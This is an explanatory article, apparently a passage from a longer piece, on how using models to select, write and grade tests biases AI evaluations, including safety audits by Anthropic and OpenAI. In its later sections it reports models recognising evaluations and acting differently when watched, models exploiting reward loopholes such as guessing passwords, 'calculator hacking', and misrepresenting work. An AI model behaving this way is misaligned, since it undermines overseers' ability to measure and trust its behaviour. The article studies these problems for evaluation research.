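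These corrections matter more now than they did in 2025 because models have improved a lot. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. If 15.4% of the answer keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Wrong keys could then account for up to 60% of Claude Fable 5.2's apparent errors (15.4 out of 25.8 points), compared with at most 17% for the model that scored 8%.

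But better answer keys don't undo the original selection. A refined set drawn from the exam still leaves out the questions that 2024 models could answer, including any that today's models would get wrong.

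## When the model that selects the test also writes or grades it

Builders often use the filter model for a second task, such as writing the test items, grading the responses or supplying the answer key. Its mistakes can then affect the score at more than one point.

In the earlier example, the company's chatbot failed on 40 of the 800 kept prompts, so the measured failure rate was 5% when the true rate was 12%. Those figures assumed perfect grading. Suppose the filter model also grades the responses and passes half of the 40 failures because it classifies the requests behind them as acceptable. The measured rate drops to 2.5%. A better judge would restore it to 5% but couldn't correct the remaining 7 points of error, which come from the missed prompts.

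Self-preference is the best-known worry about giving a model two jobs, but it is hard to measure. When one of those jobs is filtering, self-preference probably matters less than ordinary mistakes that the model repeats in both.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of favouritism is how often a judge picks its own answer over another model's. A rate of 65% could mean that the judge favours its own answers, or that its answers are better, in which case an unbiased judge would also pick them more than half the time.

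Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations with a standard model of pairwise choice. Let δ be the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the other answer, and let b be the undeserved credit the judge gives its own. Then:

chance that the judge picks its own answer = σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and a "gold" judge) is the gap between the two, averaged over all prompts:

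DBG score = average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)

If δ = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the unbiased judge picks the answer 60% of the time and the biased one 65%. The raw figure is 15 points above an even split, but only 5 of those points come from bias. The DBG score also depends on how close the contest is. If δ is 3, the same b raises the figure from about 95% to 96%, so a low score can come from a fair judge or from a one-sided comparison.

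Nobody can observe δ, so Chen and colleagues estimated the unbiased choice from the combined votes of three gold judges (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The judges they evaluated in their main tests came from other model families. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen slightly underrated itself. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, so a comparison with Llama's choices alone would have suggested mild favouritism by Qwen.

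Small models were much more biased. The smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. Style accounts for some of the bias. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

The gold judgements are only a rough standard. On 100 pairs of answers, they matched human choices 74% of the time and put the stronger model's win rate at 66%, compared with 63% for human judges. A DBG score of 2 or 3 points is therefore too small to interpret. The subtraction also removes any bias that the gold judges share. If all the models overrate answers with a confident tone, that tone is counted as quality.

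The self-preference that remains may come more from ignorance than from favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites research that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling which answer is better. A model that gets a hard question wrong may pick its own wrong answer for the same reason it gave that answer.

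### Blind judges and labelled judges

Text carries its writer's habits of phrasing, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge likes an answer's content or its style. Chae and colleagues avoided this problem by having models judge choices instead of prose. Each of ten models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, and repeated the task 30 times. All ten then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence, without knowing which model had made them.

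This task is closer to filtering than essay grading is. The selections reflected the models' preferences, even though they had no style of their own. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 lower. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly. Once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

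That figure leaves out two judges that each gave nearly everything the same score. With them included, the average was 0.18 points, but it was no longer significant in an analysis that let self-preference vary from judge to judge. Self-preference did vary considerably, so an average near zero doesn't show that any particular model is free of it.

In a second experiment, each judge again rated pairs of selections, one its own and one another model's, that it had scored almost equally in the blind test. This time the prompt described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labeled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Compared with the blind ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "another model" label lowered them.

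A filter that searches old chats seldom receives a label of this kind. The main exception is an automated pipeline in which one model writes questions and then, in the same conversation, decides which to keep. The conversation shows that the model wrote the questions, which may have the same effect as the label. Builders can easily avoid this by starting a new conversation for the filtering and deleting any column that names an item's source.

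Hiding the author wouldn't rescue the husband's question about his wife's location sharing, which the filter would reject whoever had written it.

### Tests that a model writes

A model may do better than it should on a test it wrote, but its raw score can't show this, because the test may be easy for every model. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They do this for the model's own test and for one that people wrote, then subtract:

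self-bias = (model's score / reference average) on its own test − (model's score / reference average) on the human-written test

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, a ratio of 1.10. On the human-written test, the model and the reference group both score 50%, a ratio of 1.00. The model's self-bias is 0.10.

Across seven models, the average self-bias was 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, that is a gain of about 6 points in maths and 3 or 4 in language understanding. Results for individual models are less reliable because some models had apparently seen the human-written tests in training. This raised their scores on those tests and made their self-bias look smaller.

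Yuan and colleagues then measured three possible causes separately.

| Cause | What the model contributes | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | It rewords human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject | It writes the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini rewords and answers them in place of a person | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | It supplies the answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

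The causes overlap, so the figures add up to more than the total, but wrong answers matter most. For example, suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and always gives the same answer to a given question. If it writes the answer key, it scores 100%. A second model that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes scores about 64%, plus a little for the questions where both give the same wrong answer.

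The choice of subject had a small effect here, but it is the closest equivalent to the cases a filter misses. The effect may be larger in safety tests, because maths has a fairly settled list of topics, while the writer of a safety test has to think of the harms. The choice of subject is also harder to check than a filter's choices. People can read the prompts a filter rejected, but they won't find a question like the husband's in any rejected set if the model never wrote it.

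Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to have several models write tests together. The models pool their topics, reword one another's questions and use one another's answers to correct the key. An algorithm then combines the tests in these steps:

1. Give every model's test the same weight and calculate the combined results.
2. Measure how closely the results of each test correlate with the combined results.
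3. Give more weight to the tests that correlate more closely.
4. Repeat until the weights settle.

The method reduced self-bias to almost zero, and the average correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. It works well against the quirks of a single model but can't detect a mistake that all the models share, because it measures quality by agreement with the group.

### Writing and grading together

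*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the model that writes a test also grades it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 passages per language in Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every passage into English, and the model that wrote a passage graded its translations. The table shows each model's average rank, where lower is better.

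| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define a model's self-bias as its rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two, so a negative number means the model ranks better on its own test. Claude's self-bias is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55.

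To isolate the effect of writing, they regraded the translations with MetricX-QE, a separate program for scoring translations.

| Role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Writes and grades the test | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and judged the test, but the two roles contributed in different proportions. Using an independent judge removed most of Claude's bias but only about a fifth of GPT-4.1's. A builder who replaces the judge but keeps the writer can't assume that most of the bias is gone.

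These figures may be somewhat too high because they use the other two models' rankings as the correct answer. Each of those models favours itself, so it probably ranks its rivals too low. A bias common to all three models wouldn't appear in the figures.

Xu and colleagues found two ways in which a model benefits from writing its own test. The first is that models avoided passages they couldn't translate. When Gemini had to write an English translation along with each Bemba passage, the passages became much easier, and the translation program's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. This is much like filtering out the cases a model handles badly, except that the model excludes them before writing anything.

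Second, each model kept reusing its own phrases, although it was prompted for variety. About 22% of Gemini's passages in Aymara and Bemba became heavily repetitive, and models translated their own repetitive passages better than other models did.

Choosing the most varied passages only partly reduced the bias, and the amount differed between models. Selecting for variety removes repetition, but it can't add topics or types of sentence that the model never produces. The size of the effect may differ in English. Xu and colleagues chose less common languages because the models translate common ones almost perfectly, which leaves little room to measure bias. They also found self-bias on open-ended chat prompts.

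### When a model's labels are the answer key

Research on search engines shows this problem most clearly. A search engine works much like a filter, since it decides which passages belong in the results. In the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running competition organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, systems rank passages for each query, and human assessors label passages as relevant or not. Some researchers now propose that a model could supply those labels.

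Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, simulated what would happen if the competing systems used the labelling model too. They used the 75 entries from a 2024 TREC task and UMBRELA, a labelling tool built on GPT-4o:

1. Take the passages that a system returned for a query.
2. Sort them by UMBRELA's labels, with the most relevant first, and keep the system's original order wherever labels tie.
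3. Score the new order against UMBRELA's labels.
4. Score the same order against human labels.

The score, called NDCG, reaches 1 when the most relevant passages all come first. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

Suppose someone searches for "can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets" and UMBRELA wrongly labels a page about storing ibuprofen as highly relevant. Sorting by UMBRELA's labels moves the page to the top of the results. The answer key contains the same mistake, so the system gets full credit for a page that doesn't help.

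The simulation also changed the order of the systems. Among the top 60, human labels and UMBRELA's labels originally ranked 8% of pairs in opposite orders. After the sorting, this rose to 18%, and among the top five it was seven of the ten pairs. People had labelled only 27 queries, so the result for the top five could be partly chance, but chance is a poor explanation for a gap of more than 0.2 in twelve systems' scores.

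Sorting with UMBRELA improved the systems, as measured by human labels. Using a good model to choose results is sensible, but the builder then needs something other than that model to measure them.

The systems don't need access to the exact key to benefit from it. One team entered a system designed to exploit the automatic grading, which chose passages with GPT-4o but used different instructions from UMBRELA's. The system ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels.

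Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared rankings by language models with a ranking built directly from human labels. On queries from 2019, the ranking built from human labels scored 0.89 by those labels, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's ranking scored 0.75. When Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels instead, the ranking built from human labels scored 0.86 and Flash's scored 0.95.

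They also had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not rate the rewritten versions as more relevant. Like the blind judges in the story experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not favor work just because a related model produced it. It gave high scores to rankings by models whose relevance judgments matched its own, including where both differed from people's judgments. A safety filter and a related judge could likewise agree with each other, and disagree with people, about which prompts are harmless.

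### Why a better model can lose marks

A model's labels can also make good systems look bad. Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that an answer key limits the performance a test can measure. A system that matches the key perfectly gets the highest possible score, so a system that answers correctly where the key is wrong loses a mark.

Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages as threats or non-threats and gets 100 wrong, and its labels become the answer key. A better model labels 60 of those 100 correctly but makes 10 new mistakes. A weaker model from the first model's family repeats all 100 mistakes and makes 40 more.

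| Model | True accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the key | 90% | 100% |
| The better model | 95% | 93% |
| The weaker relative | 86% | 96% |

The best of the three models comes last, behind even the weaker relative. Soboroff points out that a new model could therefore look worse than the one it replaces.

A key written by people has the same ceiling, as Soboroff accepts, because people make mistakes and two assessors often disagree about what is relevant. But the model behind a machine-made key is likely to be a component of the systems under test, or related to one. The ceiling matters less when the tested models are far below it. A strong model's key can still distinguish between weak models, at least until better ones arrive.

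Another objection is that the realistic alternative to a model's labels may be labels made by people in a hurry. Soboroff cites a Microsoft study in which a model labelled web search results more accurately than any outside contractor the company had used. His main concern is rigorous evaluation, and he accepts that model labels may be good enough as noisy training data.

He also makes an exception for a labelling model that has more information than the systems it measures, for example from learning from human labels for the same queries. Safety test builders could use this exception. A filter given only the husband's first message may well classify it as a support question. The decision is much easier if the filter also gets his later messages, in which he describes following his wife to a friend's house. The test itself can then include only the first message.

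### Separate model families and panels of judges

The usual advice is to use models from different families to select, write and grade the test. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, suggest reserving one family for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test. This stops a model from grading its own mistakes, but they warn that different families are often trained on much the same text, so some of the bias may remain.

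Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, provide evidence for both points. They took eight models that re-sort search results, from the monoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families, and had each one label passages and grade all eight. Every judge tended to give the highest scores to itself and its own family. For example, each of the two RankLLaMA models ranked itself first and the other second.

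The bias also extended beyond each judge's own family. The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges tended to rate each other's families second and Rank1 far below, sometimes close to a basic keyword search. Rank1 also came last of the three under human labels on queries from 2019, but well ahead of keyword search (its smallest version scored 0.40 and keyword search 0.25, where 1 is perfect). Rank1 writes out its reasoning before it decides and the other two families don't, so the bias may depend on similar ways of working as well as on family.

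These judges could easily have passed a routine check, because in 40% to 50% of comparisons they matched human labels or human rankings of the TREC systems better than UMBRELA did. A judge that is accurate overall can still score particular systems unfairly.

Dietz and colleagues consider a panel of judges more robust than a single judge. Several models vote, and any judge related to the target model is excluded. This removes bias towards related models and reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks, but the remaining judges can still make the same errors.

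Excluding judges related to the model being scored can also be unfair, because some judges are stricter than others. In the blind test by Chae and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave other models' selections an average of 4.92, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 4.21 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave 3.50. If these three formed a panel, an unrelated model of average quality would score about 4.2. A Claude model of the same quality would score about 4.6, because its panel would exclude Claude Opus 4.7, the strictest judge. The builder would need to adjust for each judge's severity before comparing the two.

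*TimeSeriesExamAgent* uses both remedies to build its test of how well models read charts. Claude writes the questions, and a panel of three models from other families rates their wording. The paper compared different three-member panels, found that their ratings mostly agreed, and concluded that the choice of judges doesn't bias the results. But the panels were drawn from only five models, so any two panels shared at least one member.

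The paper also replaced Claude with DeepSeek as the writer, and the panel gave the new questions similar ratings. The ratings show that the two sets of questions were about equally well written, but they don't show whether models from the writer's family would do better on them.

### Limiting models to simple checks

Another remedy is to let a model make only decisions that don't depend on the ability under test. For example, a model could remove duplicates and broken links from a set of harmful prompts while people decide which prompts are harmful.

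*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a test of how well models understand research papers. The questions and answers come from exchanges between peer reviewers and the papers' authors. Models reword these exchanges, and the model GLM-4-Plus then discards questions about grammar, questions that depend on outside sources, and replies in which the authors only promise to do something. Because the authors supplied the original answers, a model is much less likely to mark its own mistakes as correct.

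People then checked the questions in the validation and test sets and removed another 8.9%, so about 91% of what the filter kept was good, but no similar figure exists for what it discarded. Deciding whether a paper answers a question takes some of the understanding that the test measures. If the answer requires combining a table with a footnote in an appendix, a model that misses the connection may reject the question as unanswerable. GLM models are also among those tested, and they scored well below the leader, GPT-5, which rules out a decisive advantage but not a small one.

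Some checks depend on assumptions about which models are right. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* discards a type of question if weaker models do better on it than stronger ones, on the grounds that the question is probably faulty. It often is, but if the strongest models share a mistake that weaker ones don't make, this rule removes the questions that would have revealed the mistake.

As a stronger safeguard, the same project has the writing model produce short programs instead of finished questions. Each program selects a stretch of data, such as a heart recording, and calculates the correct answer from it. The programs can contain errors, but the answer key no longer depends on whether a model can read the chart.

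### Perspective API

The longest-running example in AI safety is Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that has scored text for toxicity since 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Developers used it to remove toxic text from training data, researchers used it to label datasets, and both used it to grade the resulting models.

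The tool had well-documented faults. It tended to flag African American English and harmless mentions of gay people as toxic, and it missed hostility that didn't use hostile words. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

Suppose a developer uses the tool to clean a model's training data. The tool doesn't flag "funny how the street went downhill once that family moved in", so remarks like it stay in the data. It discards a friendly conversation between two gay men because of the words they use for themselves. The trained model then produces similar snide remarks and handles conversations like the discarded one clumsily. When the developer tests the model with the same tool, the snide remarks pass, and a model scores better if it avoids mentioning gay people.

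Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop in research on reducing toxicity. Researchers trained models on labels from Perspective, then graded those models with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A model that had learned the tool's mistakes could score well because of them. Their argument rests on a literature review rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much the loop changed any model's score. They also note that Jigsaw, Perspective's developer, published more about its tool than competitors did about theirs, which made its faults easier to find.

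Changes to a labelling tool can change a benchmark's results. Jigsaw's Perspective tool supplied the labels for RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text. Jigsaw later retrained Perspective without clearly announcing each change. When researchers rescored the prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a toxicity benchmark, although the models had not changed.

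Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat these measurements. Hartmann and colleagues have published the service's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare future tools with it. They recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

Switching to another tool may not remove the old errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, has different developers, but it was trained on data that Jigsaw released for three public competitions. According to its documentation, it may label swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

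## Model filters in developers' own safety evaluations

Companies that build language models test them for safety before release and usually publish the results in a document called a system card. They often use their own models to run these tests, so one family of models may write, filter and grade the same test. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their methods in enough detail to show some of the ways selection affects the results.

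### The realism filter in Claude Sonnet 4.5's audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an automated audit in which one model probes another. An auditor based on Claude Opus 4.1 received one of about 400 short scenario descriptions, such as one in which a user opens a coding tool but gradually turns to questions about making methamphetamine. The auditor played the user, invented tools and their outputs as needed, and decided when to stop. The median investigation had at least 60 queries. Claude Opus 4.1 then judged the transcripts on measures such as "misaligned behavior", which covers both helping people do harm and harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative.

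In one transcript, the simulated user kept stating a strong opinion and then instantly reversing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied that people don't change their minds like this and that it thought the user was testing it. Refusals or remarks of this kind appeared in about 13% of transcripts. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which would make the measured failure rate too low.

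Anthropic therefore added a realism filter to the final runs. It checked single queries rather than whole test items:

1. The auditor drafted its next query.
2. A separate instance of Claude Opus 4.1 read the draft, looking for hints of a test beyond the minimum that the scenario needed.
3. If it found any, it could reject the query, and it gave the auditor feedback.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the queries that passed.

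Suppose the auditor plays the husband from the earlier example and writes, "Keep her location sharing on without her knowing. Nobody is monitoring this conversation." The scenario needs the first sentence, but the second sounds like a test, so the filter should reject the message.

The filter reduced evaluation awareness (signs that the model suspects a test) by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. That increase is small compared with the improvement of more than 50% that Anthropic reports over Claude Sonnet 4, so it doesn't change the result of that comparison. But its direction is what one would expect if the unfiltered audit had made the model look slightly too safe.

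The filter could remove only the hints that Claude Opus 4.1 recognised. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it commented on being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. These figures measure how often each model mentions a test rather than how well it recognises one, but they give some reason to think the newer model noticed hints that the filter missed.

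Here, unusually, the filter ought to miss the same hints as the target model. A hint that neither detects does no harm, so the target model itself would be a natural choice of filter.

A realism filter can also reject queries that real people would send. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as evaluations or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, largely ones in which people were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments. A realism filter based on these labels would have removed those conversations.

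### Manual review and a rerun with other companies' models

Anthropic's researchers spent dozens of hours reading transcripts and extensively spot-checked the scores. They acknowledge that many of the criteria are subjective and that the judge's decisions add uncertainty. Reading transcripts can reveal grading mistakes and clumsy scenarios, but not how the target model would have responded to a query that the filter rejected. Anthropic's account of the filter doesn't give the number of rejections or the share that were mistaken.

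Anthropic also ran a smaller audit with 111 scenarios to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 with other companies' models and to reduce any bias from using Claude models as judges. The auditors were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the judges were the same four models plus Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

This rerun had no realism filter. Anthropic suggests that this adds about 5% uncertainty, the size of the effect in its own audit. But that effect was measured on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the filter might have changed GPT-5's score by a different amount. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests more often than GPT-5 does, leaving out the filter helped it more, which could partly explain its slight lead. Anthropic couldn't check this because it generally can't read the reasoning of other developers' models.

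### Petri 2.0

The open-source version of this audit tool is Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced a version that combines a realism check with auditors and judges from different companies. A classifier checks each of the auditor's turns and flags anything implausible for rewriting before the target model sees it. The scenario therefore stays in the test in modified form.

The classifier has to ignore hints that a scenario needs. A scenario about abuse of power, for example, may need to give the model unusual authority, even if that looks suspicious. Implausible users, inconsistent tools and obvious traps are avoidable, so the classifier should flag them. Anthropic admits that the boundary isn't always clear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

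Staff also rewrote the scenario descriptions by hand. They added specific names and places, cut wording that implied a lack of oversight, and made opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and moved them later. Anthropic tested both changes on ten target models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 as auditors and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as judges.

| Change | Median relative drop in evaluation awareness on Claude models |
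|---|---|
| Rewritten scenarios | 21.7% |
| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

About half of the awareness remained. Anthropic also developed the changes by looking at suspicions that models stated, and it has no firm evidence of how much the changes reduce unstated suspicions.

Overall misaligned behaviour stayed about the same for most models, but several showed less "unprompted initiative", meaning drastic actions nobody had asked for. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that this drop was more likely due to changes in the test than to safer models. Opportunities for such actions now came later and among ordinary material, and some models overlooked or ignored them.

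Suppose an audit hides evidence of fraud in a company's email and counts how often a model leaks it to the press. When the model notices the evidence, it leaks it 30% of the time. If it notices the evidence in 90% of runs, its failure rate is 27%. If the emails are made more realistic and it notices the evidence in only 60% of runs, the failure rate falls to 18%, although the model is no more cautious. Runs in which the model overlooks the evidence count as passes without testing anything, like the benign prompts that a safety filter lets in by mistake. The audit's builder could report the failure rate only for runs in which the model clearly read the evidence, but it may be hard to tell whether a model that did nothing had understood it.

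Anthropic advises people writing new scenarios to try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. If a draft elicits no misbehavior, the writer can revise or drop it. This selection is a mild form of failure filter, and it may discard a scenario that would elicit misbehavior only from a newer model.

### Anthropic's audits in 2026

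Anthropic has since made its internal audit much larger, but its own models still run it. The table adds figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. ("Helpful-only" models have no safeguards against harmful requests.)

| Target model | Scenarios | Auditor | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | about 400 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
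| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | about 1,450 | A helpful-only model of the Mythos class | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | about 2,100 | Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only version of it | Claude Mythos 5 |

People wrote most of the scenarios, which limits one form of circularity. For Claude Sonnet 5, though, a model-based filter also selected 86 real sessions from internal use that offered especially good opportunities to undermine Anthropic or its safety work. The filter's instructions described the threats that Anthropic's risk reports had already identified. The filter could easily have rejected a session with an opportunity that didn't fit those descriptions, and Anthropic gives no estimate of its recall.

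Starting from real sessions seems to make the audit more realistic. Claude Sonnet 5 could distinguish wholly invented conversations from real ones, but on some measures it couldn't when the scenario came from a real session or ran in a working coding environment. It still voiced suspicions in about 6% of audit transcripts, more often than earlier models did.

In its third role in the September audit, Claude Mythos 5 was given access to internal discussions and asked by Anthropic whether a draft of the system card's alignment section was fair. Its review found the draft accurate but noted that the list of the audit's blind spots omitted thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could describe such behaviours well. The criticism was useful, but Claude Mythos 5 was also reviewing scores it had assigned as judge.

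The blind spots Anthropic does list include very long conversations, groups of models working together, and languages other than English. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them. This self-preference would be a concern if Anthropic used that model as a judge in later audits.

The same system card describes a case in which older models missed problems that affected a newer one, though in training tasks rather than test items. Some tasks asked Claude to use a computer but left it at a login screen without a password, and the training rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic checks new tasks for such loopholes, but it had checked these tasks with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and it hadn't rechecked old tasks after improving the process. A later review found that about half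 of the computer-use environments either rewarded cheating or left room for it. Anthropic also found that weaker models catch more loopholes when they have much more computing time and better instructions, so a filter's recall can depend on how the model is run as well as on which model is used.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI's alternative to inventing realistic scenarios is to replay real conversations. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation, and for GPT-5.4 it worked as follows:

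1. Choose user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category of misbehaviour, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with GPT-5.4 and compare the results.

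The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content: harassment, hate, extremism, violence, violent wrongdoing, non-violent wrongdoing, self-harm, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, reinforcing delusions, and encouraging emotional reliance. The other nine are misaligned actions: fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, lying about tools, misrepresenting finished work, claiming to work in the background, claiming real-world experiences, asking for needless confirmation, showing awareness of an evaluation, and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something.

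The sample doesn't represent all use of OpenAI's models. It leaves out business customers, programming tools, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data. These exclusions can bias the rates, but they don't depend on how a model classifies harm.

The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing tests made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests covered nine of the harmful-content categories across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), so there were 27 chances to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

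| | Deployment simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 changes | 20 | 16 |
| The 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold | 12 | 7 |

Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts on the larger changes were about extremism. Every model in the comparison passed all of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 responses, fell to 0.8, and then rose to 4.6. The prompts had apparently become too easy to show differences between the models, which were still failing on prompts outside the test.

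In two other cases, the failure rate on the selected prompts about violent wrongdoing rose while the real rate fell. The last error concerned sexual content, a case the simulation also got wrong.

The two methods gave different results on five of these 13 changes, and the simulation was right all five times. If the methods were equally good, the chance that one or the other would be right all five times is about 1 in 16. This is fairly good but not overwhelming evidence for random sampling, especially since changes in the same release may be related.

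### Where the simulation did badly

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations in the simulation still didn't reproduce the real rate. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They accept that the size of the errors they saw limits how far anyone can rely on the method at present.

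A much simpler forecast, the previous-rate baseline, also did well. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, so it can never predict that a new model will be worse. The simulation beat this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

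The researchers registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before the release. They improved the simulation afterwards and filed new forecasts before looking at the real rates. After seeing those rates, they corrected two errors in the baselines. In the corrected results, the simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Because of the late correction, they don't treat this result as confirmation of their hypothesis.

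### Harms that the grader can't see

Random sampling gives the husband's question the same chance of selection as any other message. But GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real responses, so any harm it fails to detect is missing from both sets of grades.

Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 100 of every 100,000 responses and the grader flags 40 of these. The next version gives harmful advice in 160, and the additional 60 are all of a kind the grader labels harmless. The simulation forecasts 40 and the check after release also finds 40, so the forecast looks perfect even though harmful advice has become 60% more common.

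OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, which offers some protection. But Williams and colleagues also point out that detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intent, and future models may reason less openly.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour depends even more on recall. The registered analysis assumed that the automated audit would find any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. If that is true and there are at most ten new kinds, finding none makes it unlikely that any occurs more than about once in 35,000 conversations. A kind that common would appear about 20 times in the sample, but the auditing model could miss all 20 if it classifies such responses as acceptable. The main evidence for the audit's recall is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. The researchers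 describe this as limited evidence based on one fairly common behaviour.

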